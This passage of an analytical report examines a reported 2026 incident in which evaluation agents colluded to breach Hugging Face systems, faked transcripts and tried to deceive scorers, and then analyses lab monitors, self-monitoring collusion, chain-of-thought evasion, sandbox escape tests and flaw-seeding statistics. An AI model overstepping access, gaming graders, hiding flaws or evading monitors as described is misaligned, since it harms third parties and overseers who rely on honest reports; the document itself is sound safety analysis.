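OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR's findings support this and give a more specific motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had not reached legitimately. After that, they mostly tried to learn how this scorer worked and then deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the answers.

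METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Most had more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
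| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The list does not include survival. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and the model that did its analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. But the agents' conduct also suggests that survival was not a motive. Agents volunteered for several of the group's experiments that risked crashing their runs or ruining their chances of passing. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their computing budget left and pressed them to help. One agent that still had a very large budget expressed concern about giving up its own chance, but reasoned "Sacrifice rational" and agreed to go ahead.

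This doesn't show that a model's weights are safe. An agent that fought to keep its own run going would be trying to preserve one instance. Self-exfiltration preserves the weights, and an instance could carry it out even at the cost of its own run. The agents in July gave up their own prospects to help the group cheat on a test. Little in their recorded behaviour suggests that they would have stopped to ask whether copying weights was allowed if it had seemed to help.

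OpenAI traced the behaviour to training. It reviewed chains of thought from earlier runs and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them when their proper tools were missing or broken, and that some had earned rewards by doing so. In rare cases, agents had also learned to collaborate through channels nobody had given them. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level while its more serious forms rose sharply. OpenAI had not intended to teach the agents any of this, but the impossible tasks then gave them a reason to use it, and 93% of the tasks they discussed on the message board came from the 22% that no model had solved.

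### How agents responded to each other's misconduct

The message board was also an unplanned test of whether instances report one another. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. METR quotes one that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. Another chose not to reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third vetoed another agent's proposal to email a researcher from a compromised account, which it regarded as social engineering, and the other agent dropped it.

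No agent alerted a human. METR's search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some concluded that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report and did not look for one. One agent posted its concern about an exposed key on the message board, as if the other agents were the right ones to tell.

In this incident, instances of the same model that discovered others breaking the rules joined in far more often than they objected. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined in alongside the research model, so running on different weights did not prevent them from cooperating. No one had assigned these agents to watch for misconduct or given them a channel for reporting it, and a model with an explicit duty to report might well do better.

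Agents also tried to falsify the record of what they had done. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions or results that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two mean different logs. Both found that the agents were mostly trying to fool automated scorers and had shown little interest in deceiving people. But a guard model that reads transcripts is also automated, so agents might try to fool it too.

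### OpenAI's tests since the incident

After the incident, OpenAI built a test to see whether its models would do the same again. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted tempting targets in the security infrastructure around them, so that a model could try to break into its surroundings instead of solving the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued those targets in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and more capable model, never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. In another test, when a separate reviewing system blocked an action, Astra never tried to get around the block.

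The difference between 56% and zero is too large to dismiss. Astra belongs to the same model family as the one whose agents took over the research cluster in July, but the later stages of its training, which shape a model's conduct, were different. This is some evidence that such training can remove the behaviour from a highly capable model, at least when the developer knows what to look for.

That last condition matters because OpenAI designed the test around an incident that had just happened, then used it on a model it had specifically trained to respect security restrictions. The environment was simulated, and a model as capable as Astra might have recognised the targets as bait. *Path to Astra* does not give the number of runs, so outsiders cannot work out how high the true rate could still be. The test also measures whether a model will attack its surroundings to cheat, and a guard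 model that was being replaced would have a different incentive.

GPT-5.6 Sol's 56% also needs careful interpretation because, as OpenAI stresses, it describes a model without cyber safeguards. OpenAI says in its incident report that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software that customers use, which is further evidence that a model's behaviour depends heavily on its setting. But even if the rate fell a hundredfold, to 0.56%, 10,000 agents would still make about 56 attempts, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the July evaluations.

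Models have become more skilled even as their measured tendency to act this way has fallen. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI now counts unauthorised action by the model itself, alongside misuse by people, as a route to severe harm it must guard against during development as well as after release.

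A model with these skills can create some of its own opportunities, so it needs fewer existing ones than its predecessors did. A rate of misbehaviour that was tolerable in a weaker model may be too high in Astra, and ruling out a lower rate takes a larger test. On August 28, four days before it published the figures, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused after the incident. The resulting model will need new tests.

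## Monitoring: a model reads the records of its own copies

Staged tests cover only the situations that researchers think of. To learn what its agents do outside those tests, a lab relies on monitors, which are models or programs that read records of the agents' work and flag suspicious behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their own models as monitors, so the model reading a record may have the same weights as the model that produced it.

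### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described the monitor it runs on its internal coding agents. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) explains that these agents are a sensitive case because they can access some of the company's systems, read the documentation and code behind its safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards.

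The monitor, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews sessions after they end. It receives the whole record, including the user's messages, the agent's chain of thought, the agent's tool commands and their results. It looks for conduct that goes against what the user wanted or against OpenAI's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a suspicious session's end, it assigns the session a category and a severity level and alerts investigators from OpenAI's Safety Oversight team and its Security Incident Response and Investigation team. The investigators see only what the monitor flags, so people normally don't read the other sessions.

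In five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real session reached the top severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. Less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local set-ups, but that could still be tens of thousands of sessions.

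Most of the misconduct the monitor found came from agents trying too hard. Tarre describes one that ran into an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways around the restriction before settling on an approach that respected it. OpenAI concluded that its instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Such incidents then became rarer but did not stop. The monitor also caught every case that employees had reported themselves, along with others that would probably have gone unnoticed. Catching the reported cases is a modest test, because employees report what they happen to notice, and those cases are likely to be easy to detect.

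Reading sessions afterwards works best for misconduct that a lab can undo. If an agent inserts a flaw into code, an alert half an hour later is probably soon enough. But if it sends a copy of the weights to an outside server, the lab finds out only after the copy is gone. OpenAI hopes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before agents take them.

### Anthropic's offline monitors

In an April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a similar system with more stages. Two monitors, both built on the older Claude Opus 4.6, read records of what the company's agents have done. The first reads only what an agent wrote, including its chain of thought. The second also reads the prompts the agent received, and it rechecks everything the first flags.

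Both monitors cover only part of the internal traffic. The first reads all of the agents' reasoning in the most common software set-ups, for most internal users, and 5% of the reasoning elsewhere that shows signs of tool use. The second samples a quarter of the exchanges in which an agent takes an action in those set-ups, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use.

A monitor that reads a 25% sample of actions will read part of most sessions, because most sessions contain many actions. If it reads each action independently with probability 0.25, it has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of reading at least one of any given ten. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, it has only an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 suspicious actions.

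The monitors flag about 1% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for people to check. A second stage discards 95% of the flags raised by the monitor that sees prompts, and summarises the rest. Researchers then review around 50 sessions a week by hand. A monitor could easily hide something at this stage, since one more discarded flag would look like all the others.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of a 186-page document, shows how much depends on coverage. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster holding very sensitive resources. The agent started others, which were also outside monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this without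 a record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

Records can also reveal misconduct that nobody saw at the time, but this may take months. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for agents that had reached the open internet, its models and other tools first picked out 9.2 million for closer review. According to The Next Web, one of the incidents Anthropic discovered in August had happened in January.

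### CLUE and the investigation of security alerts

Anthropic's security staff use Claude to investigate alerts that conventional security software raises about events such as a failed login or an unusual request to a server. Anthropic described the tool, called CLUE (Claude Looks Up Evidence), in May 2026.

Claude looks at each alert before an analyst does. It gathers context from staff messages, internal documents, code and databases to tell, for example, whether a team had planned the maintenance that set off the alert. It then labels the alert as a false positive, a true positive, malicious or expected behaviour, and adds a confidence score. Analysts can ask further questions in plain English, which Claude turns into database queries that several sub-agents run in parallel. An investigation takes three or four minutes and uses 25 tool calls on average. Anthropic estimates that one month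 of these queries and tool calls would have taken people 1,870 hours.

Before CLUE, about one in three alerts was a false positive. The rate is now 7%. This shows that analysts waste less time, but the rate would be just as low if CLUE were also dismissing some real attacks. The team reviews CLUE's labels and tracks disagreements, but is still working out how to measure how often Claude misses something an analyst would have caught.

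Anthropic also wants Claude to learn from stored transcripts of its earlier investigations. This could make Claude quicker and better informed, but it could also entrench mistakes. If Claude once wrongly decides that some kind of alert is harmless, later investigations may treat that decision as a precedent. Accountants call this a self-review threat. The team is experimenting with running several lines of investigation in parallel and comparing the results, which should catch some random errors but would help less with gaps in Claude's knowledge.

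### Whether the monitor and the agent share weights

None of these systems keeps the monitor's weights consistently separate from those of the agents it may have to judge.

| System | What it watches | Which model reads | Do they share weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding monitor | Internal coding agents | GPT-5.4 Thinking, as of March 2026 | Yes, when the agent also runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking |
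| Anthropic's offline monitors | Internal agents | Claude Opus 4.6, as of April 2026 | Not for Mythos Preview, but yes for agents running on Opus 4.6 |
| CLUE | Security alerts, whatever caused them | Claude Sonnet and Opus models | Possibly, when a Claude agent caused the alert |

Anthropic's separation in April was partly due to timing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, names Opus 4.6 as the company's most capable model and the one it used most internally, including for security and safeguards work. Agents still running on Opus 4.6 in April were monitored by another copy of the same model. By August, according to ai.rud.is, the monitor that reads prompts had switched to the newer Opus 4.8.

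When OpenAI made its monitor public, readers asked whether the latest model, if it monitored itself and started to scheme, would decide not to report what it saw. An OpenAI employee agreed that collusion was a concern the company needed to watch for and measure. On balance, the employee still favoured the most powerful models as monitors, largely because the main fault OpenAI saw in its agents was an obsession with completing the task. The employee added that several monitors, including older models, read each session.

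This is a reasonable defence against deliberate collusion. A monitor's task is to find misconduct, so a monitor obsessed with completing its task should flag more. A stronger model can also better follow what a strong agent is doing. The defence is weaker against shared blind spots, such as a workaround that seems sensible to both the agent and the monitor. The older models help to the extent that their judgement differs, but they come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same data.

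### What collusion would require

Before a monitor could deliberately cover for a copy of itself, it would have to recognise the copy's work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) traces the research on this back to 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng showed that GPT-4 could recognise text it had written. A monitor that reads an agent's full chain of thought has far more evidence than a short passage provides, and the record might even name the model. The monitor would also have to judge whether the misconduct was real or staged as a test. This is probably harder, and a monitor that covered for a staged attempt would reveal that it was protecting its copies.

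The monitor would also need something to gain from keeping quiet about a copy's misconduct. Its own run ends once it has read the record, so it would have to expect copies in other sessions to keep quiet too, in service of an aim they all shared. Copies could expect this of one another because they have the same weights and tend to reason alike. A model that cares only about its current task would gain nothing from this. Most of the misconduct OpenAI has seen is consistent with that kind of model, though the agents that attacked Hugging Face gave up their own chances in order to help the group.

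Finally, the monitors would have to withhold reports consistently, because a single report could lead a lab to search all its records. But a model's output is partly random. If 20 sessions contain evidence of the same plot and the monitor independently has a 95% chance of not reporting each one, the chance that it reports none of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The monitors would also have to keep flagging ordinary misconduct and avoid mentioning the arrangement in their chains of thought. Anthropic has examined some of its monitors' reasoning and believes that it is reasonably faithful and that the monitors disclose what they notice.

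A long conspiracy therefore looks difficult for current models, but self-exfiltration might not need one. If an agent could get its weights out in a single session, the monitor would have to withhold a report only once.

Anthropic has also looked for collusion directly. It used Claude models extensively to grade and monitor Mythos Preview during training and evaluation, and researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts by random sampling, text searches or other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses by the models and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. Anthropic then ran several small tests in which a model acting as monitor might overlook another instance's bad behaviour, and saw nothing concerning. Anthropic acknowledges that a model wrote the test scenarios, that they were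 probably not very realistic, and that Opus 4.6 did most of the grading. The tests are still the most direct public evidence on whether a lab's own model would cover for its copies, and they make it somewhat less likely that it would.

### Monitors that are lenient without meaning to be

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models judge an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate each action in different settings. In the baseline, a user presents the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appears in the model's own turn, and the model rates it either in that same response or in answer to a follow-up question. The actions included software fixes, insecure code and leaks of confidential documents by email.

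Real tests showed which software fixes worked, so the researchers could measure how well each rating separated working fixes from broken ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen broken one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| How the model meets the code | AUROC, rating its own code | AUROC, rating another model's code |
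|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | Not given |
| Follow-up question | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model puts about one pair in 100 in the wrong order when it rates in a new conversation, compared with about 11 in 100 when it rates its own work in the same response. The additional errors came mostly from broken code, which the model rated too highly when the code was its own.

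The effect on security judgements was sometimes larger. In one setting, hidden instructions in the files had led a model to write insecure code, and the model was five times more likely to approve that code when it appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation but 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason more did not reliably reduce the effect.

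The bias depended on how the action appeared in the conversation. Simply telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code changed its average rating by at most about half a point out of 10. A lab that tests for favouritism only by changing a label from "another model wrote this" to "you wrote this" could wrongly conclude that its monitor is impartial.

This is fairly good news for the labs' main monitors. OpenAI's monitor reads sessions after they end, and Anthropic's reads them offline, so both presumably see the agent's work in a new context, which Khullar and colleagues found largely avoids the bias. A lab would bring the bias back if it saved computing power by adding a question such as "was that safe?" to the end of the agent's own session. Khullar and colleagues also used simple scenarios, and they do not know how large the effect would be in long sessions with many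 turns.

Other kinds of favouritism could persist in a new context because they depend on the text itself. Wataoka and colleagues found in 2024 that models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own writing is. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found in 2025 that models also favour the output of related models, so it may not be enough for Opus 4.6 to monitor Mythos Preview. Chen and colleagues' research, also from 2025, suggests that self-preference does the most harm when the model's own answer is wrong. These studies mostly measured preferences between answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how a monitor judges misconduct. Some self-preference is also harmless, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better.

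Khullar and colleagues conclude that monitors can fail in ways that look like collusion even when the models are very unlikely to be scheming. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence of scheming, and ruling out scheming would not be enough to show that a monitor is reliable.

### What zero top-level alerts can show

OpenAI's monitor has produced no top-level alerts from real sessions. How reassuring this is depends on what share of serious cases the monitor would have caught. If there were N serious cases and the monitor caught each one independently with probability d, the chance of no alerts would be (1 − d)ᴺ. For a given d, we can then find the largest N that keeps this chance at 5% or more, treating anything lower as surprising.

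| Probability of catching each case (d) | Largest number of serious cases for which silence is unsurprising |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0% | No limit |

Tens of millions of sessions without a top-level alert would be excellent evidence that serious cases are very rare if the monitor were good, but almost no evidence if it shared the agents' fault. A monitor that cannot detect some kind of misconduct will miss it no matter how many sessions it reads.

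A lab therefore needs to estimate d, which it can do by planting test cases. OpenAI's monitor caught every attempt in a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes. But according to Tarre, OpenAI cautions that the test is easier than real work in several respects, and that the company cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misconduct in real traffic.

Anthropic's monitor that reads only the agent's output flagged all three of the deliberately misaligned models in one test, but only 72% of the suspicious chains of thought that researchers had another model write. In a separate exercise, Anthropic took five transcripts written by people playing a misbehaving agent and mixed them into a day of real traffic. The second stage brought four of them to researchers' attention, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 28% to 99%. The first stage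 also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs, but the second stage did not pass on either one.

An Anthropic exercise gives a stronger reason to value monitoring. The company trained a model to put flaws into code under particular conditions, then audited it as it would a new model before release. The audit missed the behaviour, but the monitors detected it.

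The monitors did worse when a person searched for weaknesses. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, and the monitors caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy. Anthropic believes its models would be unlikely to find such weaknesses themselves, because they did not name the most important ones when asked to guess them. It acknowledges that its protection depends significantly on its models not knowing about these weaknesses, and that an earlier Claude model that knew about them could pass the information on. A model that helps build or repair the monitor might also learn about them.

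Anthropic also expects a misaligned model to give the monitor more than one chance. Suppose that a model has many opportunities to attack and takes each with the same small probability. The chance that it attacks exactly once is highest when it attacks once on average, and is then only about 37%. Anthropic infers that the model will probably either never attack or attack at least twice. The arithmetic is right, but only the second outcome gives the monitor more than one chance. At that rate, the model never attacks in 37% of cases and attacks at least twice in 26%. Among models that attack at all, 58% do so only once. The argument is stronger for a model that attacks more often, but repeated attempts help only if the monitor might catch each of them, and a monitor that shares a policy with the agent will miss the second attempt as it missed the first.

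The best planted cases would come from the model the monitor has to watch. Khullar and colleagues found that monitors can look nearly perfect on fixed examples from other sources and then do worse on their own output. A lab that tests its monitor only on transcripts written by people or by an older model could likewise overestimate how well the monitor works.

### The monitor that was not running in July

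OpenAI says in its incident report that if its current chain-of-thought monitor had been running, it would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The breach began on July 11, and OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity that led it to the cause until July 19, so the monitor would have alerted the company at least nine days earlier.

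The monitor was not running on those evaluations because OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal coding rather than research work. The March coverage figure, under which the monitor missed less than 0.1% of traffic, was for standard internal coding, so it does not apply to the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

The claim is plausible because the agents discussed the attack openly in their reasoning, so even a monitor with the same weights might well have flagged it, provided it did the job it was given. But OpenAI is making the claim with hindsight, about a monitor it revised and expanded after the incident. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call staff had let a similar evaluation continue after an alert.

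OpenAI's monitor now covers training and evaluations of frontier models, and the company aims to extend it to all work in which a model can use tools. OpenAI has also changed how it handles alerts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of discovering concerning activity. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to stop an evaluation automatically when nobody answers.

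These rules usefully shift the burden of proof, because uncertainty now leads to a pause. But they apply only after the monitor raises an alert, so they have no effect on cases it passes.

### When the chain of thought reveals less

All the monitors that read agents' sessions rely heavily on the chain of thought, which often shows what an agent intends before its actions do. In March, an OpenAI employee could still argue that a monitor would probably notice a model planning to evade it, because the company's models seemed unable to control their chains of thought.

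That argument is weaker for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and could sometimes commit certain acts of sabotage without the company's internal monitors detecting them.

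These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, it was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI has also found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. If it can't do this, it has to do any hidden reasoning without writing it down, which may limit evasion to tasks that need little reasoning. Getting weights out of a well-defended cluster would probably take a lot of reasoning, though the final step might not.

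OpenAI also ran Astra and Sol on more than 54,000 simulated internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol. Better behaviour is a natural explanation, and the separate tests support it, but the number of flags also depends on how much of the misconduct the monitor catches. If the monitor had caught 90% of Sol's misconduct and only 45% of Astra's, the flags would have halved without any change in behaviour. Nothing suggests that the catch rate fell that far, but a lab cannot use a falling number of flags as evidence of better alignment unless it also checks that its monitor still catches the same share of misconduct as before.

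Training can make the problem worse. If a lab penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to omit the reasoning but keep the behaviour. When Anthropic added a new classifier to its higher-risk training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid rewarding this kind of evasion.

When a model monitors its own copies, the decline affects both the agent's reasoning and the monitor's. If OpenAI still prefers its strongest models as monitors, some instances of Astra will read the chains of thought of others. The monitor may then find less in the agent's reasoning, and researchers may learn less from the monitor's reasoning about why it passed a session. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways of auditing alignment that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

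## Code review and hardening: a model works on the systems that confine it

A monitor reads what a coding agent did during a session, but the lab keeps running much of the agent's code after the session ends. Some of this code confines the agents themselves by building their sandboxes, setting which files and services they can reach, and recording what they do. If one instance of a model writes such code and another reviews it, the model is helping to maintain its own confinement.

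### How much of the code the model writes

*When AI builds itself* estimates that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the codebase shared by Anthropic's engineers in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80% figure counts lines that went into production and that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. It is probably an underestimate, because the attribution has gaps and automatic generators, not people, wrote some of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they include scripts and experimental code.

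None of these figures separates out security code. Claude Code is the clearest public example of a model working on its own restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Claude Code had written about 90% of its own code. Claude most often takes consequential actions inside Anthropic through Claude Code, which usually asks the user before running a command the user has not already allowed. Claude has therefore probably written much of the software that controls when it must ask for permission.

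In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that a person had to review every change before it entered the shared codebases, which held most of the nontrivial code for infrastructure and model development but only some of the research code. A Claude model also checked proposed changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and mismatches between a change's description and its actual behavior, but it could not block a merge. By August, Anthropic listed automated review of infrastructure changes before merging as one of its safeguards on internal agents.

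Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck and that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a crude measure of work, but someone has to read them. If reviewers spent the same hours as before, they could give each line only an eighth of the time.

Reviewers may also read less carefully when they almost never find anything. Anthropic found that its employees' checks on Claude Code's commands were weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought this was probably because nearly all such checks turn up nothing malicious. Most users also let Claude Code make code changes without asking. These checks happen while someone is working with the agent. A formal review before merging is presumably more careful, but boredom could affect it too.

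An ordinary mistake in this code can weaken a safeguard. In the spring, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. It avoids such training because it might teach a model to hide its reasoning. Anthropic traced the error to misconfigurations in code that had grown messy over time, but does not say who or what wrote that code.

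### Models that test their own sandboxes

Since developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes where it trains and evaluates them. It also asks unreleased models to try to escape the software that keeps virtual machines separate, so its engineers can fix whatever the models find.

Anthropic recommends a similar test to outside organisations that evaluate its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Before the evaluation starts, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out. It is told to stop and report if it succeeds. A person supervises closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wants these organisations to run the test at length, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a short test could easily miss an escape route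 that one run in a thousand would find.

It makes sense to give this job to the model that the sandbox has to hold. A weaker model might miss a route that a stronger one would find, and few people know as many kinds of software flaw as a frontier model does. But the test is informative only if the model tries as hard as it would in a real escape attempt. The supervisor and the outer sandbox may catch a model that gets out without reporting it, but they cannot catch one that notices a way out and neither uses nor reports it.

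OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company is also investing in automation that uses its models to continuously test the isolation of workloads and networks against simulated attacks. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that failed in July, but its agents found and combined previously unknown flaws in the package service that the sandbox let them use. Continuous testing should do better than occasional testing, but a model running a routine test may not search as persistently as the July agents, which had a strong incentive to find a way through.

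After the summer's incidents, Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent evaluations for similar problems. In the evaluations run in its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had come across and used during their tasks, though none had led to a compromise of systems beyond the sandbox.

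### The flaw that a model does not report

A lab can use a model's reports of flaws without trusting the model, because an engineer can reproduce a reported flaw and test any fix the model proposes by repeating the attack. Someone still has to act on the reports. When Anthropic's automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms and left the environments in use, though the flags were still there for someone to revisit.

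If a model reviews code and reports no flaws, the code may be sound, the model may have missed a flaw, or it may have found one and withheld it. The output is the same in all three cases. Reviewers might be able to distinguish them by reading the model's chain of thought, but only if the model writes down what it noticed, and a model can recognise a simple flaw without much written reasoning.

Anthropic's February risk report covers a related danger, in which Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately inserts a flaw that later models can find easily but people cannot. Anthropic rated this as highly complex because the model would need considerable skill to create such a flaw without raising alarms. It also argued that catching a fairly low percentage of attempts would probably be enough to prevent a catastrophe. By the time of the report, neither its monitors nor its employees had found a real action that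 would significantly advance this or any of the report's other routes to catastrophe.

A model reviewing code can leave a flaw unreported much more easily than it can insert one. Any large codebase already contains flaws that people have missed, so a model that finds one only has to say nothing. Its silence leaves no suspicious change for an investigator to trace back to it. If the lab discovers the flaw later, it will look like an ordinary oversight and is unlikely to prompt the wider search that a deliberate back door would.

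When one instance finds a flaw, another instance with the same weights will often find it by reading the same code, without the two communicating.

Agents have already found flaws without telling people, though not while working as reviewers. The July agents shared the flaws they found only with one another. In a separate case that OpenAI found in its training records, an agent that had to recreate a software package discovered an unknown flaw in its testing interface, used it to copy the original, and received a high reward. Nobody had asked these agents to report flaws, so a model with that duty might well behave better. But the training case shows how a model could learn that using a flaw earns more reward than reporting it.

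OpenAI discovered the July activity because the agents used the flaws they had found. If the agents had only noticed the flaws, OpenAI would have had almost nothing to detect.

### Measuring misses with planted flaws

A lab can estimate how many flaws a reviewer misses by planting some in the code and counting how many the reviewer reports. Software testers have used this method, called error seeding, since the 1970s. If the reviewer finds 18 of 20 planted flaws, it finds an estimated 90% of flaws (its recall). If it also reports 45 real flaws, the lab can estimate that the code had 45/0.9 = 50 real flaws and that the reviewer missed about five.

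Twenty planted flaws are too few to estimate recall precisely. Finding 18 of them is consistent with a true recall anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If recall were 68%, there would be about 66 flaws in total, and about 21 would remain beyond the 45 reported.

The method also assumes that the reviewer finds planted and real flaws at the same rate. Even an honest reviewer may not, because planted flaws are often easier to find. Anthropic tested its February monitor on several sets of staged misconduct by agents, and it caught 91% of 187 cases in one set, all 37 in another and 98% of 46 in a third. By contrast, a retrospective check by Anthropic found that its automated code reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the real bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

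These two results are not directly comparable, because the monitor checked agents' sessions for misbehaviour while the reviewer checked code for bugs. The bugs behind the incidents had also already got past whatever checks existed at the time, so they were probably harder to spot than most. Catching a third of them is useful, but a lab that tested its reviewer only on staged cases could easily believe it was catching nine flaws in ten when it was catching far fewer of the flaws that matter.

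Anthropic says human engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, so the result does not measure how well Claude reviews code written by Claude. It would probably do worse on that code because the reviewer and the author would share blind spots.

A dishonest reviewer can defeat the method if it can tell the planted flaws from the real ones. It can report every planted flaw, withhold the one real flaw it wants to keep, and score 100%. Hiding the difference may be hard. In a codebase that Claude has mostly written, a flaw that a person inserts could stand out by its style. If Claude writes the planted flaws instead, another instance might recognise them as typical of what Claude writes when asked for a flaw.

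The best test cases would be real flaws that staff or outside researchers have found but the lab has not yet fixed. Nothing marks them as tests, because they were not made for one. But there will usually be few of them, and each stays open to attackers until the test is over. Restoring old flaws in a copy of the code that the lab never runs is safer, but the later fix may be in the model's training data or the project's history.

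Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Teams used language models, including Claude, to search millions of lines of code, and found both flaws inserted for the contest and real ones that nobody had known about. An organiser can calculate a team's exact recall on the inserted flaws but not on the real ones, because nobody knows how many real ones there were.

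### Comparing two reviewers

A lab can also estimate what it has missed without planting anything, by having two reviewers search the same code separately and comparing what they find. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in the same way, by marking the animals they catch and checking how many in the next catch are marked.

Suppose that reviewer A finds 40 flaws, reviewer B finds 50, and 20 appear on both lists. B has found half of A's flaws. If B's chance of finding a flaw does not depend on whether A found it, B has probably found about half of all the flaws. Since B found 50, the estimated total is

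N = 40·50/20 = 100

The two lists contain 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different flaws, so about 30 remain.

If A and B are copies of one model, they tend to find the same flaws. Suppose their lists have 36 flaws in common, but the code contains 100.

| | Independent reviewers | Copies that find the same flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by B | 50 | 50 |
| Found by both | 20 | 36 |
| Different flaws found | 70 | 54 |
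| Estimated total | 100 | about 56 |
| Estimated to remain | 30 | about 2 |
| Actually remaining | 30 | 46 |

With the copies, the lab would conclude that it had found 97% of the flaws when it had found only 54%. The review would look more thorough even though it had found fewer flaws. As before, the reviewers' failures are correlated, but here the correlation also inflates the estimate that the lab would use to detect the problem.

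Even independent reviewers can produce an estimate that is too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the code has 50 easy flaws, each of which either reviewer has an 80% chance of finding, and 50 hard ones, with a 20% chance. On average, each reviewer finds 50 flaws, 34 of which the other also finds. The estimate is then about 74, although 100 exist. The estimate can also be too high if the two reviewers concentrate on different parts of the code, because their lists will overlap very little. When both have searched the same code, a lab should treat the estimate as a minimum.

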